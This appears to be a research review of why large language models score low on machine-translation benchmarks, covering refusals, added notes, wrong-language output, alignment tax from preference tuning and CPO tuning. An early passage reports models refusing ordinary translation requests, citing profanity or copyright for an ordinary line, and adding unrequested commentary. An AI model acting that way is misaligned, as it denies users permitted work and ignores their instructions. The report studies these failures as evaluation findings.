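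GPT-4 and Aya 23 almost never refused to translate. Gemini-1.5-Pro refused most often, followed by Mistral-Large and Claude-3.5-Sonnet. When Claude refused, it mostly cited profanity, though in one case it cited possible copyright in an ordinary line of dialogue. Gemini and Mistral tended to refuse when the source had no ordinary language in it, such as a web address or a scrap of HTML. Social media posts accounted for 68% of refusals and news for 3%. Aya 23 and Phi-3-Medium sometimes returned nothing, so searching the output for apologies won't find every refusal.

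Commentary mostly appeared when the source was short and lacked context. In 83% of these cases, the model gave several translations. For example, Gemini offered two German translations of "more miniature stuff" and explained which was more colloquial. A person chatting with the model might welcome that, but a metric scores the whole answer as if it were the translation.

The researchers then removed every source segment that had triggered such behavior in any model, which was 5% of segments for German and 13% for Czech. Lower scores are better on both measures.

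| Model | MetricX-23, Czech: all | Czech: after removal | Human MQM, German: all | German: after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-1.5-Pro | 2.73 | 1.71 | 2.20 | 1.36 |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 1.96 | 1.79 | 2.28 | 1.56 |
| GPT-4 | 2.34 | 2.36 | 1.58 | 1.59 |
| Mistral-Large | 2.85 | 2.80 | 1.93 | 1.82 |

On MetricX-23, Gemini was in the top group for two of the eight language pairs before the removal and six after it.

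Removing segments is an imprecise test, because those segments might have been harder to translate anyway. GPT-4 is a useful control because it rarely added anything, and removing the segments hardly changed its scores. The Czech averages imply that GPT-4's error score on the removed segments was about 2, while Gemini's was between 9 and 10. So the segments weren't unusually hard, and most of Gemini's loss on them probably came from how it answered.

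These outputs also changed the human scores. Annotators most often marked them as additions, omissions or non-translations, with penalties from 5 to 25 points. Briakou and colleagues think this inconsistency may have skewed the rankings, so a low human score doesn't prove that the translation inside the answer was poor.

Excluding refusals from the score is generous to the model, because a user who gets a refusal has no translation. It makes sense to report the score on all segments, the score on the segments every system translated, and the number of refusals. Whether to penalize a note added to the translation is more of a judgment call. WMT warned participants in 2026 that it would treat a failure to follow instructions as a translation error, so a model that adds a note after being told not to would deserve to lose points in that evaluation.

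### Newer models and the wording of the prompt

The 2024 prompt gave three example translations but didn't forbid extra text. Briakou and colleagues mention that adding "output the translation and nothing else" works quite well, although it may not prevent refusals.

In *Why do Large Language Models Fail in Low-resource Translation?*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) tested newer open models with three prompts on 22 language pairs. The first prompt gave only the language names and the source text, the second asked for a translation, and the third also told the model to output only the target text. The table shows the share of outputs that contained no explanation and were in the right language.

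| Model | Language names only | "Translate" | "Only output the target text" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 2.7% | 0.3% | 96.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (chat) | 39.3% | – | 96.8% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 44.4% | 72.0% | 90.9% |
| Tower-Plus 72B (tuned for translation) | 94.9% | 94.7% | 96.1% |
| Qwen3 30B (instruct) | 96.0% | 96.7% | 96.7% |

Adding a few words to the prompt took Gemma from almost never giving a clean translation to nearly always giving one. In one output that wasn't clean, it translated two sentences about oil prices into Czech and then added a bulleted "Explanation of choices" in English, full of markdown. A comparison of Gemma with Qwen3 under the plain prompt would mostly have measured Gemma's tendency to add extra text.

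The remaining 3% or so may be false matches. The researchers searched for words such as "explanation" and "analysis", which also occur in ordinary translations, and nearly all the models had a similar rate under the third prompt.

Including examples in the prompt can also reduce extra text. In *Yes-MT's Submission to the Low-Resource Indic Language Translation Shared Task* (2025), 66% of translations came with extra text when the prompt had no examples, compared with 0.18% when it had ten. None of these studies covers the newest commercial models, so anyone scoring those should check the outputs directly.

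Some additions are hard to strip. In one output from the 2024 competition, Command R+ put a translator's note about Cerberus in the middle of a Chinese sentence. Vasileva and Sim (2026) describe subtler cases from commercial translation work in *Fabricator or dynamic translator?*. One Dutch translation had "North Korea's" missile program where the source had only "its". Their company's reference-free quality model had rated some outputs with additions as "good" when the correct label was "adequate". They also tried a program that matches each word of the output to the source and flags any run of two or three words with no match. It can't catch a single added word, and lowering the threshold would produce too many false alarms. An invented detail is an accuracy problem, so the lower score is fair even if the sentence reads well.

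### Whether preference tuning causes the notes and refusals

Preference tuning plausibly causes some of these low scores. Since raters tend to favor longer answers, a tuned model could learn to add unrequested explanations to its translations. Raters tend to mark refusals down, but developers also have reviewers judge safety, and a model trained on those judgments could become too cautious to translate a swear word in a tweet. Supervised fine-tuning could also teach either habit if the example answers contain it.

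None of these studies compared the same model before and after preference tuning. But tuning needn't make a model add extra text. GPT-4 and Gemini-1.5-Pro were both preference-tuned, yet GPT-4 added almost nothing and Gemini-1.5-Pro added the most.

If tuning caused the notes, it lowered the score by adding text rather than by changing the translation's style. The translation itself might be word for word what the untuned model would have written. Scoring the translation without the note separates the note's effect from the effect of wording, which could still explain any remaining gap.

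### The wrong language or script

A language detector can catch most outputs that are in the wrong language. *Evaluating the Impact of Verbal Multiword Expressions on Machine Translation* (2025) used one and found that 99.89% of the English-to-Turkish outputs of LlaMAX, an open multilingual model, were not in Turkish. The paper removed such outputs before reporting scores. This is reasonable for studying how systems handle certain verb phrases, but the resulting scores don't measure how often a system produces output in the requested language.

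A low overall rate of wrong-language output can also include a high rate in one language pair. In Qian and Scherrer's tests, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored about the same in its chat and reasoning modes on almost every pair. But from Arabic to Hebrew, the reasoning mode scored 66.8 on COMET-22 and the chat mode 78.7. Across all 22 pairs, the reasoning mode used the wrong language in 1.9% of outputs and the chat mode in 0.4%. If the extra cases all came from the Arabic-to-Hebrew pair, they would make up about a third of its outputs, which could explain much of the drop.

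Script needs a separate check because a language detector may report the right language even when the script is wrong. Serbian uses both Cyrillic and Latin letters, and WMT treated them as separate targets in 2025. "Prodavnica je zatvorena u ponedeljak." is a correct Serbian sentence, but it shares only the full stop with the same sentence in Cyrillic. Converting the output to the reference's script and rescoring it shows whether this was the problem.

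### Long documents, line breaks and metric settings

Many evaluation scripts match output lines to reference lines by position. If a model adds a line break or merges two paragraphs, the script compares every later line with the wrong reference. The signs are a wrong line count and scores that drop sharply partway through a document.

This is still a common problem. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which models had to translate whole documents and keep the paragraph breaks. GPT-4.1 did this for 97.1% of the data, Gemini 2.5 Pro for 95.1%, Claude 4 for 67.5% and Llama 3.1 8B for 27.1%. The failures came from length limits or lost paragraph breaks. When a model failed, the organizers had it translate the document one paragraph at a time. This repaired the alignment, but some models then translated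 much more of the test than others without seeing the surrounding text.

Someone who already has misaligned output can realign it by meaning. Lavie and colleagues describe SEGALE-QE, a metric that splits both texts into sentences, matches them and gives any added or missing sentence the worst possible score. Truncation can also happen inside the metric. COMET-22 processes at most 512 tokens of each text, so the end of a long document doesn't affect the score.

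The settings of a lexical metric matter most for languages written without spaces. sacreBLEU's default tokenizer, which splits text into words, can treat a whole Chinese sentence as one word, so a single different character prevents any match. Lavie and colleagues used separate tokenizers for Chinese, Japanese and Korean. sacreBLEU produces a signature that records the tokenizer, smoothing and version. If two scores have different signatures, it is safest to rescore both sets of outputs with the same settings.

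### Weak ability in a low-resource language

Sometimes a model scores low because it can't translate the language well. Qian and Scherrer's results for English into Tamil, a language with much less training data than Chinese, are a clear example. Qian and Scherrer used the third prompt, so notes and refusals are unlikely to be the main cause of the low scores.

| System | COMET-22, Chinese | COMET-22, Tamil | BLEU, Chinese | BLEU, Tamil |
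|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Translate | 89.05 | 90.19 | 43.74 | 12.51 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 87.93 | 90.10 | 41.07 | 9.71 |
| Tower-Plus 72B | 88.80 | 60.38 | 45.32 | 0.50 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 87.46 | 62.35 | 40.94 | 0.47 |

Tower-Plus has the highest BLEU score of the four in Chinese but scores almost zero in Tamil. Its COMET-22 score in Tamil is about 30 points below Gemma's on the same sentences, more than twice the largest change Sandrini saw from swapping one model-made reference for another. Across all the language pairs, Tower-Plus had only slightly more flagged outputs than Gemma. Even if all the extra ones were in Tamil, they would make up about 14% of the Tamil outputs. The study had no human ratings, but a difference in style is very unlikely to explain a gap this large.

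Gemma's BLEU score in Tamil is also low, yet its COMET-22 score is about as good as Google Translate's. Tamil expresses much of its grammar through word endings, which makes exact word matches rare. *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* (2026) examined translations into English from two African languages, Dinka and Kanuri, and found that systems with BLEU scores of around 10 often invented their output. In many cases, everything they produced for a set of medical conversations was made up, including some religious, racist or violent content. A BLEU score of 10 can therefore come from a usable translation in one language pair and from fabrication in another, so it makes more sense to compare systems within one pair than to judge a score alone.

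To look for a cause, Qian and Scherrer measured the share of each model's vocabulary that appears when its tokenizer processes text in a given language. The share was especially low for Tamil, Khmer and Hebrew, and for most models its correlation with COMET-22 scores was between 0.5 and 0.7. This fits with the models having seen too little of these languages, but COMET-22 scores aren't strictly comparable across languages, which weakens the evidence. Preference tuning could also weaken an ability the model once had, but testing only the finished model can't show whether that happened.

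Low scores can have several causes at once. Moore, Owusu and colleagues (2026), in *Nsanku*, tested 19 models on Bible verses in 43 Ghanaian languages. The best, Gemini 2.5 Flash, averaged 24.60 on BLEU and 29.16 on a version of chrF. The most likely reason for the low scores is that the models translate these languages poorly, but the two averages are oddly close. For comparison, *Is MT Ready for the Next Crisis or Pandemic?* reports 21.21 and 42.42 on the same two metrics for Gemini's translations from Nigerian Fulfulde. Something unusual in *Nsanku*'s outputs or scoring may explain the small gap. The models may also have seen the English verses in training, which could have raised some of the scores.

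The best test for weak translation ability is to have someone who reads both languages check 20 or 30 outputs. If nobody is available, a strong system can translate the outputs back into the source language. Fabricated content usually remains in the back-translation, where someone who can't read the target language can spot it.

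## Whether general preference tuning lowers translation scores

The belief that preference tuning lowers translation scores comes mainly from InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues scored the model before and after tuning in 2022 and called the drop an alignment tax, meaning a loss on standard benchmarks that follows preference tuning.

The models translated 1,500 French sentences from WMT's 2015 competition into English, with either just an instruction or 15 example translations in the prompt. The table gives BLEU scores for the largest models (175 billion parameters). PPO (proximal policy optimization) is the reinforcement learning algorithm OpenAI used for preference tuning.

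| Model | BLEU, no examples | BLEU, 15 examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 38.92 | 39.93 |
| After SFT | 36.90 | 35.07 |
| After PPO | 24.16 | 26.58 |
| After PPO with pretraining data mixed in | 34.28 | 36.76 |

Without examples, the PPO model scored 12.7 points below the SFT model. It even scored below the smallest GPT-3 (1.3 billion parameters), which scored 30.65. But the model OpenAI calls InstructGPT, shown in the last row, dropped much less. The next table shows how far each tuned model scored above or below the SFT model of the same size.

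| Size | PPO, no examples | PPO, 15 examples | InstructGPT, no examples | InstructGPT, 15 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B | −5.7 | −3.1 | +0.2 | +2.9 |
| 6B | −8.0 | −1.8 | −2.8 | +1.8 |
| 175B | −12.7 | −8.5 | −2.6 | +1.7 |

With examples in the prompt, InstructGPT beat the SFT model at every size. The largest InstructGPT still scored about 3 points below GPT-3, but SFT had already lowered the score by more than that. So the 12.7-point drop occurred with a training recipe that OpenAI later changed.

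The SFT scores are also an imperfect baseline for the PPO scores. OpenAI trained the SFT models for 16 passes over the example answers, but started the PPO runs from models that had made two passes with some pretraining data mixed in. That difference in training could explain part of a 2- or 3-point gap in scores, but is unlikely to explain a gap of 12.7 points.

### Why pretraining data helped when a larger KL penalty did not

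During PPO, the model trains only on its own answers to the tuning prompts. For InstructGPT, these were prompts from OpenAI's customers, overwhelmingly in English. To counter the benchmark losses, OpenAI added a term to the objective:

$$\gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\mathrm{pretrain}}}\big[\log \pi(x)\big]$$

Here $x$ is a passage from GPT-3's original training text, and the term grows when the model gives that passage a higher probability. The weight $\gamma$ was 27.8. In effect, the model continued to train on next-word prediction while it was tuned to score higher on the reward model. OpenAI's raters liked the resulting models about as much as the ones trained without pretraining data, so most of the BLEU loss was not necessary to win their approval.

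OpenAI tested a seemingly simpler fix on the 1.3B model by increasing the KL penalty, which is meant to keep the model close to an earlier version of itself, in this case the original GPT-3. Even at 100 times the usual strength, the penalty didn't fully repair the losses on SQuAD and DROP, two reading comprehension benchmarks, and the reward fell sharply.

This is probably because the penalty compares the two models only on answers to the tuning prompts. A model can stay close to GPT-3 on requests for stories and product ideas while drifting on tasks that those prompts rarely include. Pretraining text covers far more of what GPT-3 could do. But OpenAI didn't report this test for translation, so a larger penalty might have worked better there.

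### Averaging the weights from before and after tuning

*Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found a similar drop in an open model, OpenLLaMA-3B. The researchers first trained it on ChatGPT conversations and then tuned it on general preferences for helpful and harmless answers. They mainly used rejection sampling, in which the model writes 32 answers to each prompt, a reward model picks the best, and the model trains on the selected answers before the next round. As the reward rose, BLEU on French-to-English translation kept falling.

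The team then compared ways to soften this trade-off, including stopping early and penalizing changes to the weights. Most of the methods protected the benchmarks at the cost of some reward. The best trade-off generally came from averaging the model's weights from before tuning, $\theta_0$, with those from after it, $\theta$:

$$\theta_{\mathrm{avg}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_0+\alpha\,\theta$$

Averaging needs no further training, and changing $\alpha$ moves the model between its untuned and tuned versions. On translation, averaging beat OpenAI's approach of mixing in pretraining data, even when that approach used four times as much pretraining data as tuning data. The pretraining data used was only 1.6 billion of the 1.2 trillion tokens in OpenLLaMA's pretraining set, so it may have contained very little that helped with French.

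Lin and colleagues also tried a refined version that gives different parts of the network their own $\alpha$. They tested it on two larger open models tuned with DPO. BLEU rose from 36.55 to 37.23 for Zephyr-7B-β and from 38.09 to 38.71 for Zephyr-7B-Gemma. Both models also did slightly better on a chat benchmark judged by GPT-4. The gains are small, and we can't tell how much BLEU the models had lost because the comparison leaves out their scores before DPO.

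### Lost ability, a changed format or freer wording

Both studies measured translation only with BLEU, without human ratings, so the drops could mean that the models translated worse, presented their answers differently, or chose wording further from the references. Some of the other results help narrow down the cause.

The effect of the examples suggests that format or wording was part of the problem. Fifteen example translations are too few to teach a model French, but they show what the output should look like. They raised the 6B PPO model's score by 4.7 points while the SFT model's fell by 1.5, which closed most of the gap between them. At 175B the examples helped less, and an 8.5-point gap remained.

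OpenAI's scoring script cut every output at the first line break, which could also have heavily penalized some formats. The cut would remove a note placed below the translation, but if a model began with "Here is the translation:" on its own line, the script would have scored only that line. The paper doesn't report how often this happened, if at all.

The results on InstructGPT's other benchmarks support the same conclusion. On the reading benchmarks SQuAD and QuAC, the model writes an answer, and a script counts the words that answer shares with a reference answer. On three others, the model chooses from a fixed list, so phrasing doesn't matter. These are the 175B scores without examples in the prompt.

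| Benchmark | Scoring | After SFT | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Word overlap | 57.7 | 43.7 |
| QuAC | Word overlap | 45.2 | 34.5 |
| HellaSwag | Choice from a list | 75.3 | 74.3 |
| RTE | Choice from a list | 57.0 | 70.4 |
| SST | Choice from a list | 90.7 | 92.0 |

The last three scores should also have fallen if tuning had damaged the model's understanding of language in general. Similarly, Lin and colleagues found that their model's common-sense scores, which count correct answers, rose at first while its translation and reading comprehension scores fell. This is suggestive at best, because the benchmarks also test different skills. InstructGPT's summaries are an exception, since their overlap scores barely changed.

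General preference tuning can also make a model worse at some tasks. *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models* (2026) reports results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model that Meta had already tuned, after further tuning on a public dataset of preferences for helpful answers. The model's helpfulness score rose from 61.6 to 65.4, but its accuracy fell from 84.9% to 76.3% on grade-school math problems and from 66.5% to 62.8% on short programming tasks.

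A more conversational style doesn't explain wrong answers to math problems. Some of these answers may have failed because of their format, since the model also became worse at following instructions, but that probably doesn't explain all of them. Tuning on a random subset of the same data kept most of the gain in helpfulness and lowered the math score by less than 2 points. The paper didn't test translation, but if tuning can make a model worse at arithmetic, it could presumably make it worse at translation too.

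The recovery with pretraining data fits both this explanation and the style explanation. Training on old data again is a standard remedy for forgetting, but pretraining text also contains a lot of ordinary translated prose, which would pull the model's wording back toward what GPT-3 would have written. The effect of averaging the weights is ambiguous in the same way, because averaging partly undoes every change that tuning made.

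The largest drop is probably too big for style alone to explain. When Freitag and colleagues added post-editing to make a system's German more natural, BLEU fell by almost 5 points while human ratings rose. The 175B PPO model lost more than twice as much, and it scored below the 6B PPO model with and without examples. The larger model probably also had a problem with its translations or their format. OpenAI said it was releasing samples of its models' outputs on these benchmarks, so someone who reads French may still be able to check.

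### Whether tuning makes a model more fluent

The usual explanation for low scores assumes that tuned models write more naturally. *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues, 2025) tested how different kinds of training affect fluency in Norwegian, meaning whether the text reads as though a native speaker wrote it. The models answered Norwegian prompts rather than translating text.

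The researchers took a model pretrained on a lot of Norwegian text and trained it briefly on 1,000 English conversations to teach it to answer prompts. They then trained one copy with reinforcement learning, using Mistral Nemo to score the overall quality of the answers the copy wrote. Mistral Nemo is multilingual, but its own Norwegian was poor. They trained another copy with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on answers machine-translated from English.

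Five native speakers compared the fluency of the models' Norwegian answers to 100 prompts. With ties counted as half a win, the model trained with reinforcement learning won 67.5% of its comparisons with the SFT model and 91.8% of those with Mistral Nemo, which had been the judge during its training.

The reinforcement learning did not necessarily make the model fluent. On an automatic fluency score that agreed well with the native speakers' judgments, the model rose from 87.5% to about 93% in the first 50 training steps and then stayed there. Samuel and colleagues attribute the early rise to the model no longer answering in English. The SFT model's fluency fell as training went on. When they repeated the reinforcement learning with eight different judges, the judges' own fluency ranged from 39% to 84%, but the trained models all scored between 92% and 94%.

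They argue that the model learned fluent Norwegian in pretraining and kept that fluency because it was then trained only on its own sentences. Training on translated text introduced translationese. Even one pass over a small translated dataset before reinforcement learning lowered the final score from 94.2% to 91.0%.

This complicates the usual explanation, because a tuned model's natural style may come from pretraining, and its SFT data may have made it sound less natural. SFT on translated text could even raise the model's BLEU score, since many human references also contain translationese.

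Tuned models can also sound foreign. *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?* (Guo, Conia and colleagues, 2024) compares descriptions of Wikipedia topics written by six open instruction-tuned models with texts written by people, in English, Chinese and French. One measure is how much the vocabularies of the two sets diverge, where a lower score means they are more alike. In English, Llama 3.1 scored 26.8, while two sets of human texts compared with each other scored 23.1. The corresponding scores were 33.3 and 25.9 in Chinese, and 31.5 and 24.3 in French.

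The researchers attribute this to the influence of English, though Llama 3.1's sentence structure, by their measure, was further from human writing in English than in the other two languages. They then used DPO to train models to prefer human-written Chinese to deliberately distorted versions, and the models' Chinese became more natural. Preference tuning can therefore improve naturalness when the training pairs reward it. General assistant tuning may reward it only slightly, especially in languages the raters don't read.

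### Tuning changes style differently at each company

There is decent evidence that preference tuning changes a model's vocabulary in English. In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) studied why models overuse words such as "delve" and "intricate". They used Meta's Llama to find words that preference tuning had probably made more common, then asked people to choose between versions of a text with and without such words. People systematically preferred the versions with them. If the reference translation uses "look into", a model that writes "delve into" gets a slightly lower BLEU score.

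But the effect varies between models. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted em dashes per 1,000 words in essays by 12 tuned models. Many readers take these long dashes as a sign of AI writing.

| Model | No instruction on format | Told to write plain prose |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
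| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Published essays by people averaged 3.23, ranging from 0.33 to 17.12. BLEU counts punctuation marks as words, so two companies' models could lose different numbers of BLEU points for dashes alone, and one sentence in the prompt could change the size of the loss.

Freeburg argues that preference tuning determines how often models use dashes, raising the rate at OpenAI and lowering it at Meta. The evidence is thin because OpenAI's untuned models aren't public. Llama 3.1 8B can be compared before and after tuning. The untuned model produced four dashes in about 8,000 words, and the tuned one produced none. Headings, lists and other markdown features fell from 28 to 5. Tuning thus made this model's formatting plainer, though people usually expect the opposite.

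Tuning can also make a model's wording more uniform, though this effect too varies widely between models. Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, had models answer each of 790 questions ten times and counted how often all ten answers were worded similarly enough to form a single group. This happened for 1.0% of questions with the untuned Qwen3-14B and 28.5% with the tuned version. Among tuned models from other families, the figure was 5.5% for a small Llama, 1.0% for Mistral 7B and 0.5% for Tülu 3. Uniform wording makes differences from the reference less likely to average out over a test set, which could matter a lot for Qwen's translations but hardly at all for Tülu's.

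*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, describes preference tuning as changing which outputs a model favors among those it can already produce. On that view, the effect on translation depends on what the raters rewarded and what the model could write before tuning. Both vary between companies, so a lower translation score for one company's model after tuning is poor evidence about another's.

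### A newer model whose translation score rose

*Tower+* (2025) describes a family of open models built for both translation and general chat, and reports scores after each stage of training. A stage of weighted preference optimization, a relative of DPO, substantially improved chat, instruction following and translation (measured with the neural metric XCOMET-XXL). A later stage of reinforcement learning, on tasks whose answers a program can check, made no measurable difference to translation.

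So preference tuning doesn't have to lower translation scores. But *Tower+* was developed to translate well, so it is weak evidence about a model tuned only as an assistant. It also used a neural metric, and BLEU may still have fallen, as it did for the Vicuna-based model in *A Preference-driven Paradigm for Enhanced Translation with Large Language Models*.

A better test would be fairly easy to run, because Zephyr and Tülu 3 are both available in versions from before and after preference tuning. A researcher could have both versions of each model translate the same texts, strip out any notes, score the translations with BLEU and a neural metric, and ask bilingual raters which they prefer without telling them which is which. If BLEU fell but the raters saw no loss of accuracy, that would be good evidence for the style explanation, at least for those models.

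## What happens when a model is tuned on translation preferences

OpenAI tuned InstructGPT on requests of all kinds and measured the side effects on translation. Other researchers have tuned models on translation alone, training them to prefer one of two translations of the same sentence. Commercial developers may do little of this, but the results are easier to interpret because the researchers decide exactly what the model learns to prefer.

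### Where the pairs come from

Asking bilingual people to compare translations is slow and expensive, so researchers usually use a neural metric instead. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* started with ALMA-13B, an open model built for translation, and 2,009 sentences for each of five language pairs. Each sentence had three translations: the human reference, GPT-4's and ALMA's. Two metrics that don't need a reference, KIWI-XXL and XCOMET, scored all three. The translation with the highest average score became the preferred one, the one with the lowest became the rejected one, and the third was discarded.

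The human reference is treated the same as the model translations. In one of the paper's examples, a Chinese sentence about Haiti's electoral council, the reference gives only the abbreviation "CEP", while GPT-4 and ALMA spell out the council's name. ALMA's translation scored higher than the reference on XCOMET for 60% of sentences translated into English and 35% of those translated from English.

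Human evaluators supplied a small extra set of preference pairs by comparing Google Translate with GPT-4 on 1,056 Wikipedia sentences in each of two directions. Adding these pairs to the training data made almost no difference to ALMA. The evaluators preferred GPT-4 to Google by 435 to 418 into German and by 412 to 362 into Chinese, with the rest tied. On the WMT test sets, however, Google's BLEU score was 2.9 points higher than GPT-4's into German and 5.6 points higher into Chinese. This comparison is loose because the evaluators read different sentences from those in the test sets, but their choices don't suggest that GPT-4 was the worse translator.

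### The CPO loss

Contrastive preference optimization (CPO) is a variant of DPO. DPO measures the model's probabilities against those of the starting model, so it has to keep two models in memory. CPO drops the starting model and adds a second term:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\log\pi(y_w|x)-\beta\log\pi(y_l|x)\big)\;-\;\log\pi(y_w|x)$$

$x$ is the source sentence, $y_w$ is the preferred translation, $y_l$ is the rejected one, and $\pi(y|x)$ is the probability the model gives to translation $y$ of $x$. Training lowers the average of this loss over all pairs, with $\beta$ set to 0.1.

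The first term shrinks as the preferred translation becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Training can therefore reduce it by making the preferred translation more probable or the rejected one less probable. For example, if the log-probabilities are −20 for the preferred translation and −15 for the rejected one, the first term is 0.97. If training lowers the rejected translation to −45 and leaves the preferred one at −20, the term falls to 0.08, even though the model is no more likely to produce the preferred translation than before.

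The second term, the ordinary SFT loss on the preferred translation, guards against this because it shrinks only when that translation becomes more probable. In practice, plain DPO on the same pairs slightly lowered ALMA's scores, while DPO with this term added achieved about two thirds of CPO's gain on KIWI-XXL for translation out of English.

Neither term in the CPO loss depends on why the metric preferred one translation. The model learns to keep clauses if the rejected translation left one out, but it also learns to avoid plain wording if the rejected translation was equally accurate and only worded more plainly. CPO also has no KL penalty to keep the model near its starting point.

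### BLEU fell, and bilingual raters preferred the result

These are ALMA's average scores for translation from English into five languages.

| ALMA-13B | BLEU | COMET-22 | KIWI-XXL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 31.87 | 87.00 | 82.66 |
| SFT on the preferred translations | 30.90 | 87.07 | 82.42 |
| DPO | 30.87 | 86.77 | 82.07 |
| CPO | 27.03 | 87.74 | 85.74 |

CPO lowered the model's BLEU score by almost 5 points, while both neural metrics rose. KIWI-XXL was used to help pick the training pairs, so its rise is weak evidence of better translation. The rise in COMET-22 is stronger evidence, because that metric was not used to pick the pairs and it compares the output with the reference. BLEURT-20, a reference-based metric from a different family, also rose, from 75.0 to 76.0.

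The paper includes estimates of how often a gap on each metric agrees with human raters. By those estimates, a BLEU loss this large should mean a worse system more than 85% of the time, and a COMET-22 gain this large should mean a better system about 85% of the time. Because these two predictions conflict, at least one must be wrong for this system.

The researchers collected human ratings for only one direction, Chinese to English. Four bilingual speakers each rated both models' translations of 100 sentences from 0 to 6, mostly on how well they preserved the meaning, without knowing which model had written which. The average rating was 5.16 for the tuned model and 4.86 for the other. The tuned model's translation was better in 37.5% of cases and worse in 22.2%, and the rest were ties. BLEU in this direction fell from 25.46 to 23.23 after tuning.

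So in at least one case, preference tuning lowered BLEU while making translations more accurate. But nobody rated the translations out of English, where BLEU fell most.

The main example in the paper's appendix passage "Stop Using BLEU" is less convincing than the human ratings. On Czech to English, the WMT winner scored 64.14 on BLEU and GPT-4 scored 46.86, but the reference-free metrics KIWI-XXL and XCOMET both rated GPT-4 higher. The researchers suspect that the winner had trained on text very close to the test set, which would produce many exact matches. That may be true, but COMET-22 also rated the winner higher, by 89.00 to 87.26. The example shows that BLEU was wrong only if one already trusts the reference-free metrics over both BLEU and COMET-22. It is easier to accept the paper's more moderate claim that BLEU can show whether a weak system basically works but becomes less useful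 among strong systems that can phrase things in many ways.

### The human references caused much of the drop

*Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?* repeated this experiment and then varied parts of it. It used the same starting model and source sentences, but mostly picked the pairs with xCOMET-QE alone, which is XCOMET run without a reference. These are the results for translation out of English on the 2022 WMT test data, with CometKiwi as another name for KIWI-XXL.

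| Training | xCOMET-QE | CometKiwi | chrF | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 91.91 | 81.17 | 49.49 | 28.28 |
| SFT on the preferred translations | 92.38 | 81.67 | 50.28 | 28.91 |
| CPO, all three candidates | 92.75 | 83.60 | 47.69 | 25.63 |
| CPO, no human references | 92.44 | 81.97 | 50.67 | 28.55 |
| CPO, ALMA's own samples only | 92.87 | 83.47 | 49.11 | 27.57 |
| CPO, reference always preferred | 86.97 | 80.01 | 39.81 | 17.62 |
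| CPO, GPT-4 always preferred | 90.50 | 78.81 | 50.22 | 27.00 |

With all three candidates, CPO again raised the neural scores and lowered the lexical ones, while SFT on the same preferred translations raised all four scores. For translation into English, CPO also raised chrF, from 58.53 to 59.83. Removing the human references from the candidate pool eliminated the drop in lexical scores. So preference tuning doesn't inherently cause the drop, and neither does using a neural metric to choose the pairs.

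An obvious explanation is that the model learned to avoid human wording because the metric often rejected the human reference. The training pairs offer some support. Measured against the references, the rejected translations averaged 78.5 on chrF and the preferred ones 76.0. Both averages are high because they include the references themselves, which score 100, while GPT-4's and ALMA's translations scored around 60. These averages imply that the reference was the rejected translation in a little under half of the pairs and the preferred one in roughly 40%.

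But in the other results, training a model to prefer the text closest to the reference moved its own translations much further from new references. When the researchers made the reference the preferred translation in every pair, chrF fell by almost 10 points. They also tried choosing the pairs by chrF, which always makes the reference the preferred translation. That model's chrF fell to 42.50 for translation out of English, and from 58.53 to 45.32 for translation into English.

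The difference between the two translation directions fits this pattern. For translation into English, XCOMET tended to rate the reference below the machine translations, so references were mostly the rejected text in training, and the model's chrF rose. For translation out of English, references were more often the preferred text, and chrF fell. The harm seems to come from training the model to prefer human references to machine translations, and much less from training it to reject them.

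The paper shows that CPO is sensitive to the mix of candidates but doesn't establish why. One plausible explanation is that human translations differ from machine translations in many small ways that nobody could predict from the source. A model can't learn those choices from a few thousand pairs, but it can learn to avoid the predictable wording that machine translations share. That would lower its score, because predictable wording is the most likely to match a reference the model has never seen. SFT on the references doesn't train the model to avoid any rejected text, and it left chrF at 50.12, slightly above the starting model.

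The resulting translations were apparently worse in Czech but not in Russian. With the reference always preferred, BLEU into Czech fell from 27.42 to 14.25 and xCOMET-QE fell from 90.80 to 79.03, which looks like a real loss of quality. BLEU into Russian also fell, from 25.86 to 15.76, but CometKiwi barely moved, xCOMET-QE rose slightly, and MetricX, an error estimate for which lower is better, improved from 2.04 to 1.73. Judged by BLEU alone, the model would seem to have become much worse at both languages.

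### Neural gains without much lexical loss

Removing the references reduced the gain on CometKiwi from 2.4 points to 0.8. However, the experiment with ALMA's own samples shows that a model can improve on neural metrics without moving away from the references.

For that experiment, ALMA wrote 50 translations of each sentence. The researchers paired one that scored somewhat better than ALMA's usual output with one that scored somewhat worse. The model trained on these pairs kept nearly all of the gain on CometKiwi, and its chrF was only 0.4 points below the starting model's. On the 2023 test data, chrF fell by 0.8 points, compared with 3.0 points for the model trained on all three candidates. The paper suggests that translations from one model tend to have similar properties. If so, the metric's preferences within each pair depend less on style, and the model learns more about quality.

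The last row of the table reverses the usual pattern. Training ALMA to prefer GPT-4's translations raised its chrF and lowered its CometKiwi score. On the training sentences, GPT-4's translations were already closer to the references than ALMA's, with a chrF of 60.9 against 58.3. So GPT-4's style doesn't always put its translations further from a human reference than those of a model built for translation.

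All of this rests on automatic scores, since the paper includes no human evaluation.

### Ratings from professional translators

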